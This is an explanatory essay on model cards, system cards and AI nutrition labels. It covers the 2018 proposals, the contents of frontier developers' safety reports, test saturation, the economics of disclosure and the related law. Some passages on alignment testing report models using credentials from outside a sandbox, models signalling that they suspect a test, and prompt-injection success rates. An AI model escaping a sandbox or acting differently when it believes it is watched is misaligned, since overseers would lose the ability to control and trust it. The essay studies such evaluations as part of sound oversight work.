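# Model cards, system cards and AI "nutrition labels": what developers publish about capabilities and safety, and what publication achieves

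## What model cards, system cards and nutrition labels are

A model card is a document that an AI developer publishes with a trained model, describing its intended uses, test results and limits. A system card does the same for a finished product, covering the model and the filters, tools and usage policies around it. An AI nutrition label is a shorter, fixed-format summary of a model, or of the data behind it, that readers can quickly compare with other labels. Researchers proposed the model card and the nutrition label in 2018, and companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic now publish system cards with their major models.

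People write the rules that ordinary software follows, so an engineer can read a tax program's code to learn how it treats a late payment. A model instead gets its behavior from training, which adjusts a large set of numbers, called parameters, until the model's outputs fit a collection of examples. Reading those numbers reveals very little about how the model will handle a new photograph or question, so people have to run it on many inputs and count the errors. This gives only an estimate, and Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues (2018) note in *FactSheets* that nobody can ever know a model's true expected error.

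A customer who gets a model without its test results discovers its errors only by using it. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, complained that people found most faults this way. Their example is Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab, who found that commercial face-recognition systems failed to detect her own face. She and others then measured the problem. Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018), in *Datasheets for Datasets*, cite one such test of three commercial programs that guess a person's gender. The programs were nearly perfect on lighter-skinned men and wrong on up to 33% of darker-skinned women.

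### The proposals of 2018

Between March and October 2018, four groups proposed written records as a remedy.

Gebru and colleagues took their idea from the electronics industry, where every component comes with a datasheet listing its operating characteristics and test results. They wrote questions for a dataset's creators, from why they made it to who maintains it, and stressed that the answers do not prove what the dataset contains. In *The Dataset Nutrition Label* (2018), Holland, Hosny and colleagues proposed a summary built from seven modules. Some modules show statistical plots, but the only compulsory one covers basic facts such as the file name and licence.

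At IBM, Arnold and colleagues designed the FactSheet to cover the whole service that a customer buys. A speech translator, for example, may chain together several models, and the combination can be unsafe even if each model is safe. They modelled the FactSheet on the supplier's declaration of conformity, in which a manufacturer gives written assurance, usually based on its own tests, that a product meets a standard. Mitchell and colleagues at Google proposed the model card, a record of one or two pages, and presented it at a conference in January 2019. Datasheets and model cards remain recommended practice. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), for instance, advises organisations to admit no training dataset to their registries without a datasheet.

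### What goes into a model card

The template has nine sections. Mitchell and colleagues filled it in for a program that detects smiles in photographs.

| Section | What the developer supplies | Entry for the smile detector |
|---|---|---|
| Model details | Developer, date, version, type of model, contact | Google and the University of Toronto, 2018, version 1; a convolutional neural network, a common kind of image model |
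| Intended use | Main uses and users; uses to avoid | Cartoon smiles on photographs, details for blind people, finding smiling photographs; not for judging emotion |
| Factors | Groups, equipment and surroundings that could change performance; which of these the tests cover | Gender, age, race, skin type, camera, lighting and humidity could matter; the tests cover gender and age |
| Metrics | Error measures, decision thresholds, uncertainty | Four error rates at a threshold of 0.5, with 95% confidence intervals |
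| Evaluation data | Test data and the reasons for choosing them | The test portion of CelebA, a public collection of celebrity photographs |
| Training data | The same detail if possible, otherwise at least the mix of groups | The training portion of CelebA |
| Quantitative analyses | Results for each group and for combinations of groups | Charts by gender and age |
| Ethical considerations | Sensitive data, risks, steps taken against them | The faces belong to public figures |
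| Caveats and recommendations | Gaps in the tests, further work | No results by race or skin type; only two gender classes |

The results by group are central to the proposal. A smile detector can mark an unsmiling face as smiling or miss a smile, and the card measures each kind of error in two ways. The false positive rate is the share of unsmiling faces that the program marks as smiling, and the false negative rate is the share of smiling faces that it misses. The false discovery rate is the share of faces marked as smiling that are not, and the false omission rate is the share of faces marked as not smiling that are. At the chosen threshold, the card gives a range of 4% to 14% for all four rates.

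The results look worse when they are broken down by group. The false discovery rate is much higher for older men than for anyone else, so many of the older men the detector marks as smiling are not smiling. Men as a whole also have a higher false negative rate, so the detector misses more of their real smiles. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that the detector may not suit a diverse audience, and suggest training it further on pictures of older men.

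An average easily hides this. In an invented example, the program marks 1,000 faces as smiling, 100 of them older men. If it is wrong on 5% of the other 900 and 14% of the older men, it makes 45 plus 14 mistakes, or 5.9% overall. A reader who saw only that figure would not know that the rate for older men was nearly three times the rate for everyone else.

The template also asks developers to check combinations of groups, such as older men, because checking men and older people separately may not be enough. Mitchell and colleagues illustrate this with a 1976 lawsuit against General Motors. The company hired women as secretaries and Black people in its factories, so the judges found no discrimination against Black women, even though the secretaries were white and the factory workers were men.

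The smile detector's example card gives no results by skin type, even though errors on darker-skinned faces were a large part of the case for model cards. The results are missing because no public collection of smiling faces had skin-type labels. The developers acknowledge this in the card's caveats. That disclosure has some value, but readers still can't tell how the detector performs across skin types.

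### From model card to system card

OpenAI was an early adopter of the template. When it released the largest version of GPT-2, a text generator, in 2019, it included a model card based on Mitchell's proposal alongside the model on GitHub. Hugging Face, a site that distributes models, quotes a passage from the card in which OpenAI declines to support any use that needs the generated text to be true.

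A card for a single model is a poor fit for a product that has other parts. Meta's *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022) gives the example of an image classifier that could help to remove harmful posts in one product and recommend posts in another. *System-Level Transparency of Machine Learning*, by Meta researchers (Alsallakh, Cheema and colleagues, 2022), therefore proposed a document that describes a system's components, how they interact and what data they use. Meta's pilot described how Instagram ranks its feed. The difference between describing a model and describing a system matters most for safeguards (measures against harmful use or behaviour, such as refusal training, filters, monitoring or limits on access), because several of them lie outside the model. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card*, about an image generator, lists refusals by ChatGPT and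 classifiers that screen the user's prompt. A card for the image model alone would leave these out.

The document grew to sixty pages with OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* in 2023. It covers usage policies and monitoring for abuse as well as the model, and much of it reports red-teaming, in which people or programs try to make a system fail. It has far more about danger than Mitchell's template asked for, and far less about how OpenAI built the model. The accompanying *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) withholds the model's size, the computing power used in training and how the dataset was constructed, citing competition and safety. Reports from frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the limit of current capability, have since become longer. All Things How's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card* gives a count of 232 pages for one Anthropic model of April 2026. These reports also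 include tests against capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which the developer requires stronger safeguards.

Developers use "model card" and "system card" loosely. In a list of corrections to its report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic (2026) changed "model card" to "system card" on one page, but a few lines later it called the previous model's report a model card.

### How far the food-label comparison holds

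The AI nutrition label is named after the "Nutrition Facts" panel, which a 1990 US law required on many packaged foods. The panel works because every producer must report the same quantities in the same units, using accepted measurement methods, and because a regulator, the Food and Drug Administration, can act against false panels. The panel also compares each quantity with a "Daily Value", so shoppers can tell whether 10 grams of fat is a lot.

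An AI card has fixed headings at most. Mitchell and colleagues expected developers to tailor the sections to the model and left the choice of measures open. Two developers can therefore report different measures under "Metrics", so that readers can't compare their results.

Measurement is the harder problem. Two competent laboratories should find about the same amount of fat in a food, but a model's error rate depends on both the model and the test. Moving the smile detector's threshold away from 0.5 changes the balance between missed smiles and false ones, and different photographs would give different rates again. With current language models, a score also depends on the harness, the software that supplies the model with tools, memory and instructions during a test. It depends too on elicitation, testers' efforts to bring out a model's full ability through prompts, tools, extra attempts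 or further training. Arnold and colleagues recognised in 2018 that a supplier who chooses the metrics and test conditions can choose flattering ones. They wanted both standardised precisely enough for customers to repeat the tests themselves.

None of the four proposals was backed by a regulator. Arnold and colleagues argued for starting with voluntary declarations, since compulsory outside checks on immature requirements might stifle a young industry. That worry was reasonable when nobody had agreed on what to measure, but voluntary declarations left readers dependent on the developer's word. Mitchell and colleagues wrote that a card's value depends on its authors' integrity, and they thought it unlikely that anyone could soon standardise cards enough to prevent misleading ones.

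A supplier's declaration of conformity is a better comparison for a model card than a food label is, because the supplier, like the model's developer, tests its own product and vouches for the result. But the supplier declares that its product meets a particular standard, and a developer writing a model card in 2018 had no such standard to name.

A common format may still help even if no law requires it. Holland and colleagues describe a "Privacy Nutrition Label", designed at Carnegie Mellon and Microsoft to sit on top of ordinary privacy policies. In user tests, people found information faster and more accurately with it than with other formats. These results don't show whether the information a company discloses is true.

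### How publication could make systems safer

Publication might help readers choose and use models better. Someone building a photo app for a retirement home could read the smile detector's card and pick a different program. Mitchell and colleagues hoped that readers would include buyers, software developers, policymakers and people affected by a model without their consent. Those affected might use a card to seek a remedy. *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024) repeats a concern that the format serves practitioners and regulators better than it serves the people affected.

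Outsiders can also test the published claims by looking for counterexamples, meaning evidence that a claim about a model is false for some use or group of inputs it covers. A large set of ordinary photographs of young women on which the smile detector missed 40% of the smiles would seriously challenge its card. One misread face would not, because the card already reports several errors in every hundred.

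A flaw here means systematic behaviour that contradicts what the documentation says or implies about a model. A vulnerability is a specific weakness that an attacker can exploit, whether or not the documentation mentions it. If a printed sticker on someone's cheek made the detector report a smile every time, that would be a vulnerability even if the card didn't mention stickers. A false sentence from GPT-2 is not a flaw in this sense, because OpenAI had said it did not support any use that requires the text to be true. Since flaws depend on the documentation's wording, a developer who writes vaguely enough, or rules out enough uses, is hard to contradict.

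Some of the people who look for such faults work for third-party evaluators, organisations outside the developer that test a model or review the developer's evidence. Many practise coordinated disclosure, which means telling the developer privately first and publishing after an agreed or announced period. The delay matters because attackers can read the published findings too. Meta acknowledged in 2022 that too much detail in a system card could help someone reverse-engineer or attack the system.

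Finally, developers may fix faults to avoid embarrassment or legal liability. Such fixes are called hardening. They change a model or its safeguards to make a known kind of failure rarer or harder to cause. Before launching GPT-4, OpenAI trained it to refuse more harmful requests than an early version had and added classifiers to its monitoring, though it called the protections brittle in some cases. Hardening is less effective for an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, because the developer cannot recall or patch the copies already out. The pressure to fix faults might even lead to changes before anyone reads the document. Gebru and colleagues opposed automating datasheets because they wanted dataset creators to think about the questions and change course while they still could.

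The second worked example from Mitchell and colleagues shows how hard it is to credit a fix to publication. It concerns Perspective API, a service that scores online comments for toxicity. Version 1 performed poorly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and version 5 did much better. A routine model card might have helped the team find the bias earlier, as Mitchell and colleagues suggest, but users noticed the problem and the team reduced it before the card was written.

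## What frontier developers' reports contain

Much of a frontier developer's report in 2026 explains why the company thought the model was safe enough to release. The main companies' reports have roughly the same parts, but in different orders. Anthropic's system cards, for instance, put benchmark scores in section 8, after the safety tests.

### The parts of a report

Reports usually describe training only briefly. Anthropic's Transparency Hub (2026), a web page that summarises its system cards, lists the training data for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, as public information from online sources, public and private datasets, user data, and synthetic data produced by other models. It describes the data for Claude Fable 5.1 in the same words, so readers cannot tell how the two models' training data differ.

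Capability scores come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. One benchmark, ExploitGym, requires a model to turn a known software vulnerability into a working attack that reads a secret password. A model can sometimes reach the password through a different vulnerability, so an AI judge checks whether it used the intended one. In the results Anthropic gives for Claude Mythos 5.1, each model judged its own attacks, so a model that judged leniently would have raised its own score.

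Refusal and misuse tests measure how often a model helps with harmful requests and how often it refuses legitimate ones. Anthropic tested Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model released in October, on 300 harmful and 300 legitimate requests about elections. Haiku responded safely to every harmful request and refused one of the legitimate ones (0.33%). Anthropic also ran longer conversations in which another AI model, playing a user, repeatedly tried to make Haiku break the rules. Haiku responded appropriately throughout 98% or 99% of these conversations, depending on whether it ran in Anthropic's own app.

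Models do worse as agents, carrying out tasks on a computer, than when they only answer questions. Anthropic gave each model 61 harmful coding requests, such as writing malware, and ran each request ten times. Haiku 5.5 refused 84.3% of the time and the more capable Opus 5.5 only 81.0%. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports that this was the lowest rate of any model evaluated. Anthropic ran these tests without the extra filters in its products, so a customer's harmful requests would probably fail more often.

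Agents also face prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that the agent reads. The measured success rate depends on how many tries the attacker gets, so a developer who counted only single attempts could publish a much lower rate for the same model. If an attack works once in 200 tries, and each try is independent, the chance that it works at least once in 15 tries is 1 − 0.995¹⁵, or about 7%. Anthropic reports that attackers had a 7.1% chance of succeeding within 15 attempts against Haiku 5.5, compared with 83.2% against the older Haiku 4.5.

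Dangerous-capability tests measure how much a model without filters could help someone with bad intentions. They usually cover biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks. Anthropic also tests whether a model could do AI research on its own, and xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) includes a section on harmful manipulation. In one of Anthropic's cyber tests, Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, found 89.6% of 1,829 previously published vulnerabilities, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

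Alignment tests check for behavior that the developer did not intend, such as lying to users or breaking out of a sandbox, a walled-off computer environment. For the Opus 5.5 report, Anthropic had another Claude model build scenarios that tempted Opus 5.5 to cross a boundary, and it tried to do so in 1.5% of cases. Anthropic then used a harsher test for Mythos 5.2, with more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, most of them solvable only by escaping. Opus 5.5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.3% of those scenarios, Mythos 5.2 in 3.1% and Mythos 5.1 in 21%. The two rates for Opus 5.5 differ because the tests differ, so the fall from 21% to 3.1% between Mythos 5.1 and 5.2 on the same test is more informative than any single rate.

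Even that comparison has a weakness. Help Net Security notes that Mythos 5.2's outputs expressed suspicion of being tested more often than those of any other recent Claude model, which Anthropic thinks makes its behavior in real use harder to predict.

The section on safeguards describes what limits public access to these abilities. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, but organisations have to apply for Mythos, which has looser limits. If Fable's classifiers (automated filters) block a request about cybersecurity or biology, an older Claude model answers instead. Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1, a change users will notice. It also described the safeguards as equally robust, but users cannot check that claim themselves.

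Reports also describe outside testing. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and two organisations, METR and Frontier Design, tested the 5.2 models. Finally, the developer states which capability thresholds it thinks the model has reached and which safeguards it will release the model with.

### How a test becomes a decision

Outsiders can't easily check how a developer gets from test scores to a release decision. In the Opus 5.5 report, for example, Anthropic considered two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. It treated the model as having reached the lower one, CB-1, but judged that it had not reached the higher one, CB-2.

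Before running any tests, developers set out a threat model, an account of who might do harm and how. Anthropic considers two cases. In one, a person with a basic technical background makes a known chemical or biological weapon. In the other, somebody develops a new weapon, which today takes rare expertise. Developers have little history to go on, so they rely partly on judgement. The scenarios in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* draw on published research, case studies, expert surveys and the judgement of Google's own experts, and Google calls its estimates of harm highly uncertain.

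The two capability thresholds follow from these cases. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help the person in the first case. Anthropic has changed the definition of CB-2 in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for dangerous capabilities. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a third-party record, compares the versions. The old wording described a model that assists moderately resourced teams backed by experts. Under the new wording, the model must be able to stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon.

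Anthropic calls this a clarification, but the new threshold looks higher. A model that saved an expert team months of work without being able to replace the team's best scientist might meet the old description but not the new one. Neither version defines the threshold numerically.

The reports then describe the tests. The cheapest to run are automated, such as predicting the properties of RNA sequences and designing new ones. Anthropic used only automated tests in this area for Haiku 5.5 because that model is not at the frontier. For stronger models, it also works with human participants and experts. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes a trial in which groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a bioweapon. One group had only basic internet resources, while another also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy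 Deloitte graded the plans, and the gap between the groups' scores is called uplift, meaning the help the model gave. With groups this small, one unusually skilled person can change the result, so a narrow gap would prove little.

*Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes the results of a more recent exercise with Mythos 5.2. Participants worked with the model on one of two scenarios, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and the other about rare earths. In the bacteriophage scenario, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model, as did 14 of 16 in the rare earths scenario. Graders estimated that people without the model would have needed 15 working days to reproduce the reports, up from 8.4 days for Opus 5.5. Yet no report so far has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

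A low score is reassuring only if the testers drew out the model's full ability. Anthropic therefore ran these evaluations of Opus 5.5 without its product safeguards, and for a test of covert influence campaigns it used a variant with less safety training, which refuses less. Such steps may not be enough, and in *Claude Opus 5*, Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic's tests of that model did not draw out its full ability. The teams who worked with Mythos 5.2 also reported significant trouble with the product and its tools, so their results may understate what the model could do with a smoother setup.

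The testers then need a baseline, which can be a person without the model, as in the uplift trial, or an earlier model. For CB-2, Anthropic relied heavily on comparing Opus 5.5 with an earlier model, Mythos 5.1, which it had judged, with some uncertainty, to be below the threshold. It found the two similar. Mythos 5.1 had itself shown modest gains over Mythos 5 and Opus 5. Anthropic later used the Opus 5.5 result to support the same conclusion about Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, both weaker models. Each comparison is reasonable, but several modest gains in a row can add up to a large one, and a mistake about one model carries over to the next.

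Expert red-teaming provided the deciding evidence on CB-2. The experts found that Opus 5.5 struggled to produce original ideas and sometimes misrepresented research because it relied on papers' abstracts. It also made scientific errors that users without expertise in the area did not notice. Anthropic concluded that the model could not substitute for scarce human experts.

Readers can follow this argument, but they can't tell how close the decision was. Mowshowitz, who agrees that Mythos 5.2 also falls short of CB-2, wants Anthropic to say what number would have changed its conclusion. The graders' estimate of working days nearly doubled from one model to the next, yet the conclusion stayed the same. Anthropic could reasonably reply that a model which speeds up work on an unfeasible plan has not replaced an expert. But that reply depends on the feasibility scores, and Anthropic has published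 no threshold for them.

Doubt led Anthropic to treat the lower threshold, CB-1, as reached, but not the higher one. Its summary for Mythos 5.1 says that nobody can be fully confident whether any model gives significant help with known weapons, so Anthropic assumes that its capable models do and protects them accordingly.

The choice of safeguards partly makes up for this. Opus 5.5 has the classifiers that go with CB-1 and broader limits on biology research that could be used for good or harm. Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 have the same official status but only the classifiers, because Anthropic considers them much weaker at developing new weapons. The company is therefore making finer distinctions than its thresholds require.

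The conclusion about residual risk, the risk that remains after the safeguards, is again a judgement in words. Anthropic called the catastrophic risk from Mythos 5.1 in this area "low but not negligible". Opus 5.5 has the same expanded biology safeguards as Fable 5.1, the public version of Mythos 5.1.

Anthropic uses numbers more directly when it assesses whether a model can do AI research. On an internal test built from engineering problems its staff had solved, Opus 5.5 scored 55.8%, well short of the 85% the company would expect from a model able to replace its research staff. Anthropic also looks for a sustained doubling in the pace of its own progress that it can attribute to AI, and reports that it has not seen one. Both thresholds are clear, but the 85% is an estimate and the doubling is difficult to measure.

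In November, Mowshowitz cited a METR estimate that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, possibly as much as 3. The estimate concerned a newer internal model, but he argues that Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Mythos 5.2 had reached the threshold either. The threshold is a factor of two, and the estimate is too uncertain to show clearly whether the speedup is above or below it.

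OpenAI also combined test results with expert opinion when it assessed GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it announced on 7 August that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber ability, a threshold in its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI no longer expressed this doubt when it released the model on 3 September. Its *Safety overview* (2026) states that Astra meets the threshold because, with the right tools and access, it can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

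### When every model passes

A test is saturated when every model passes it or every model fails it, so its scores no longer distinguish between models. Anthropic reports, for example, that Opus 5 responded harmlessly to 100% of the single-message harmful requests about child safety in its tests. Anthropic learned more from longer conversations, in which the model sometimes accepted an innocent-sounding story at first, then refused once the bad intent became clear.

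A perfect score also does not rule out failures. Haiku 5.5 made no mistakes on 300 harmful election requests. If its true failure rate were 1%, it would still have about a 5% chance of that result, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is 0.049. The test is therefore fairly good evidence that the rate is below 1% for requests of that kind, but it cannot distinguish one failure in 200,000 from one in 2,000, a difference that is important for a product that handles millions of requests.

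Saturation causes more trouble in dangerous-capability tests, because developers use them to rule abilities out. A model that fails an easy version of a dangerous task almost certainly cannot do the hard version, but one that passes may or may not be able to. *Surprises hidden in the Claude Opus 4.5 System Card* (dave.engineer, 2025) reports that in November 2025 benchmarks alone could not rule out the next capability level for Claude Opus 4.5, so Anthropic fell back on expert judgement and a survey of its own staff.

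Staff are a reasonable source because they use the model every day on long, messy work that no benchmark reproduces, and they know what a competent colleague can do. But they also work for the company that wants to release the model, and they may guess what their answers will lead to. Three months later, Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, agreed with Anthropic's decision on that model but wrote that the company's process "is breaking down". He worried that a method could give the right answer for Opus 4.6 and still fail to detect when a later model crossed the threshold.

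Developers can also write harder tests. Opus 5.5 scored 55.8% on the engineering test, so that test can still measure improvement in better models. New biology tests seem to be arriving more slowly. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* found no automated CB-2 test newer than the one in the Opus 4.8 report of May 2026. It urges Anthropic to develop new ones with outside groups, run larger human studies and commission independent risk assessments. Larger studies would help most with the problem of tiny groups, but they are slow, and Anthropic released Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 and the 5.2 models within about seven weeks.

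Sometimes a benchmark's expected answer is wrong. dave.engineer quotes Anthropic's example of a simulated airline whose rules forbid changes to the cheapest tickets. When a customer wanted to change flights, the expected answer was a refusal. Opus 4.5 instead found a better answer that the rules allowed, which was to upgrade the cabin first and then change the flights.

### How the developers' reports differ

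The reports differ most visibly in length. Reported page counts run from 26 for Google's Gemini 3 to 319 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's Opus reports grew from 150 pages for version 4.5 (dave.engineer's count) to 212 for version 4.6 (ypyl, 2026, *Anthropic Releases Claude Opus 4.6 System Card*) and, as mentioned earlier, 232 for version 4.7. OpenAI writes less. Mowshowitz, in *GPT 5.5*, called OpenAI's report on that model "stingy" after reading two of Anthropic's.

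A longer report has room for more tests and for the details that make a score meaningful, but it may still omit important information. In his review of *Claude Opus 4.5*, Mowshowitz found that Anthropic and Google had both withheld some results, although one report was 150 pages long and the other was brief. Page counts are also an unfair way to compare companies. Google DeepMind's *Frontier safety* explains that Google puts a summary in its model card and the full results in a separate safety report, so counting only the card's pages understates what Google discloses.

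Samadi, in *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, proposes a better test, which is whether an outsider can trace the reasoning from a measured behavior to a safety claim, then to the measures against the risk, and then to an account of the risk that remains. If a step is missing, even a long and candid report may give the reader little more than a summary of the company's judgement. By this standard, Anthropic's decision on CB-2 does fairly well up to the expert findings, but the step from those findings to the threshold is weak.

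Anthropic's Transparency Hub is a much shorter alternative to the full reports, and it comes close to the nutrition label that Holland and colleagues had in mind. It summarizes every model under similar headings, such as release date, training data and acceptable uses. But the subjects covered by the safety results vary by model. Anthropic highlights political even-handedness for Sonnet 5.5, elections for Haiku 5.5 and disordered eating for Opus 5.5. Someone choosing among the three would have to read the full reports to compare them on all of these subjects.

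Readers need a report when they start using the model, so its publication date matters. Anthropic dated its Opus 5.5 report 22 September 2026, the day of the release. OpenAI also published its safety overview of Astra on the release day. It then updated the Astra system card on 22 and 29 September, the second time to add information on a set of always-on agents built on the model (OpenAI, 2026). Google DeepMind's *Model cards* gives 13 October as the date of the latest update for Gemini 4 Argon, which Google had announced on 30 September, but the list doesn't show whether the card first appeared with the model or two weeks later.

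Updates can change what a result means. Anthropic first wrote in its *System Card* (2025) for Opus 4.5 that it had trained the model only on the public training problems from ARC-AGI-1, a reasoning benchmark. It later corrected this to a mix of the public training and test problems. The reported scores came from a separate set of problems that Anthropic had not trained on. In its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8, it changed a test's limit from one million tokens, the small units of text that a model processes, to an unlimited budget. This correction concerns elicitation, since a model with more room to work may score higher. Anthropic also rewrote part of another report after changing how a safeguard behaved. Anthropic and OpenAI both provide change logs, so anyone who quotes these documents can and should note the version.

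The safeguards differ with the danger each company is most worried about. For Astra, Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) lists stricter isolation, encryption of checkpoints (saved copies of the model) and monitoring of the model's tool use. OpenAI also planned to limit the most advanced cyber functions to a group of testers at first, according to its *Path to Astra*. Anthropic's expanded safeguards for Opus 5.5 concentrate on biology. xAI organises its April report on Grok 4.20, which is no longer its newest model, around malicious use and loss of control, and also assesses the model's abilities with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Meta calls its document on Muse Spark, another April model, a Safety & Preparedness Report.

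Companies also differ in how much they say about outside testers. Anthropic names METR and reports that its findings on AI research in Opus 5.5 were consistent with Anthropic's own. Google did not name the organisations that tested Gemini 3, and Mowshowitz objected that readers could not judge whether the testers were trustworthy. A named tester can at least confirm or dispute what the company reports. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) mentions feedback from nearly 200 early-access partners, but partners trying out their own uses are not a substitute for a team looking for a particular danger.

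The same report also covers GPT-5.5 Pro, which is the same model as GPT-5.5 with extra computing power at the time of use. OpenAI generally treats GPT-5.5's safety results as strong evidence about Pro, and tests Pro separately only where it thinks the extra power could materially affect the risk. This saves work, but it relies on OpenAI correctly predicting where the extra power will matter.

Evidence on Chinese developers is thinner. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute found no human uplift trial from DeepSeek or Zhipu AI. It found none from Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI or xAI either; Anthropic was the exception. By October 2026 Anthropic had published some newer safety results for Chinese models, which are useful even though a competitor chose the test. Its summary for Haiku 5.5 charts resistance to prompt injection for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Qwen 3.8 and GLM-5.3 alongside Anthropic's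 own models, but Anthropic did not test these three on tasks that involve operating a computer through its screen.

### Risk reports on a schedule

Developers publish a system card when they release a model, but the risk can change between releases. Anthropic therefore also publishes periodic risk reports that are not tied to any one launch, including editions in February and August 2026. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) is organized by threat model. Its chapter on the first threat, sabotage by an AI system, identifies the models concerned and then sets out its argument in numbered claims. One claim covers what to expect given experience with earlier models and the incentives in training, and the next covers what Anthropic found when it tested the models' alignment.

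In the August edition, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behavior from very low to low, a change that no system card would have prompted. Recently disclosed incidents during cybersecurity testing had made the company less certain. The Opus 5 report of 24 July had still rated the risk as very low. The reports on Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 all use the new rating.

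Anthropic's summaries refer readers to the latest risk report for a fuller description of the biology safeguards, so they need two documents to understand one model. Someone who reads only the July report on Opus 5 will also see a risk rating that Anthropic revised within weeks.

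## Why developers publish, and what the law makes them publish

Developers published model cards for years before any law required them to. Economists explained in the early 1980s why a company might voluntarily reveal its product's faults.

### Why silence should look like bad news

In a simple example, many companies each sell a product whose quality is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 100. Each company knows its own number, but buyers don't. A company can publish a test result for free that proves its product's quality. Buyers pay a price equal to what they believe the quality to be.

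If every company kept quiet, buyers would assume average quality and pay 50. A company with a quality of 80 would lose 30 by staying quiet, so it publishes, and so does every other company above 50. Buyers then know that the silent companies are all below 50, and pay them only 25. That gives every company between 25 and 50 a reason to publish. The price for a silent company's product falls to 12.5, then to 6.25, and so on until almost everyone has published. Sanford Grossman reached this result in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981), as did Paul Milgrom in *Good News and Bad News* (1981).

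Boyan Jovanovic's *Truthful Disclosure of Information* (1982) added a cost of publishing. Suppose that cost is 10 and quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100. Let *t* be the quality at which a company gains equally from publishing and staying silent. Every company below *t* stays silent, and buyers pay these companies their average quality, *t*/2. A company at *t* would get *t* − 10 by publishing. Setting *t* − 10 = *t*/2 gives *t* = 20, so the bottom fifth stays silent and sells at 10. A company with a quality of 15 does better by staying silent, because publishing would leave it with only 5.

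On this theory, a law requiring everyone to publish would change the behavior of only the worst fifth. Jovanovic found that companies publish more than is good for society, because publishing uses resources and mostly moves money from one seller to another.

AI developers have behaved partly as the theory predicts. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) describes how companies began in September 2023 to publish their rules for handling severe risks. By December 2025, twelve companies had done so, including Microsoft, Amazon and NVIDIA. But twenty companies had promised to publish such rules, so the consequences of staying silent were evidently too mild to make the others publish quickly.

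A later comparison also gives the theory some support. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a panel of experts graded nine companies using public documents and a survey. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered the survey. Alibaba Cloud, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral didn't, and they received the four lowest overall scores. They may have had the most to hide, but the grades depend partly on the survey, so a company with good practices could have lowered its score by not replying.

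### Where the theory breaks down for AI

Readers of a system card usually can't check its claims, whereas buyers in the theory can trust whatever a company publishes. For example, readers can't check Anthropic's claim that the safeguards on Fable 5.2 are as robust as those on Fable 5.1. If the maker of a poor product can publish the same claim as the maker of a good one, buyers learn little from the claim or its absence.

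Buyers in the theory also notice when a company has published nothing. Suppose half of them don't and still pay 50 for a silent company's product, while the other half pay *t*/2 as before. A silent company then gets 25 + *t*/4 on average. Setting that equal to *t* − 10 gives *t* = 46.7, so nearly half of the companies stay silent instead of a fifth.

AI developers also choose which tests to report. If a model's scores on five tests were independent and equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 100, the best of the five would average 83, although the average score would be 50. Readers could correct for this if they knew how many tests the developer had run, but the developer need not tell them.

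Finally, the theory assumes that buyers care about the quality a company reveals, but a business that wants an assistant for its accounts has little reason to pay less for a model because it could also help a stranger make a weapon. The people at risk are mostly not the customers, so the market puts little pressure on a developer to publish its results on dangerous capabilities. This seems the best argument for a legal duty to publish. Jovanovic's argument does not apply here, because he assumed that only buyers and sellers are affected.

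### Reasons to withhold

The theory leaves out some of the reasons developers have for withholding information, the most familiar of which is protecting trade secrets. California's Assembly Bill 2013, which is separate from the state's law on frontier models, requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. The law firm Goodwin (2026) counts twelve categories of information that developers must give for any generative AI system made available since January 2022. xAI sued in December 2025 to block the law. According to PPC Land, the company called it an "unconstitutional trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" and argued that it also violates the right to free speech.

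The case went to appeal, where the Open Markets Institute joined a brief defending the law. The institute argues that basic facts about training data can help people identify bias and copyright problems. Supporters can add that the law requires only high-level summaries, which is a fair answer to concerns about secrecy. But a summary can be too general to help anyone, as with Anthropic's identical descriptions for Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1.

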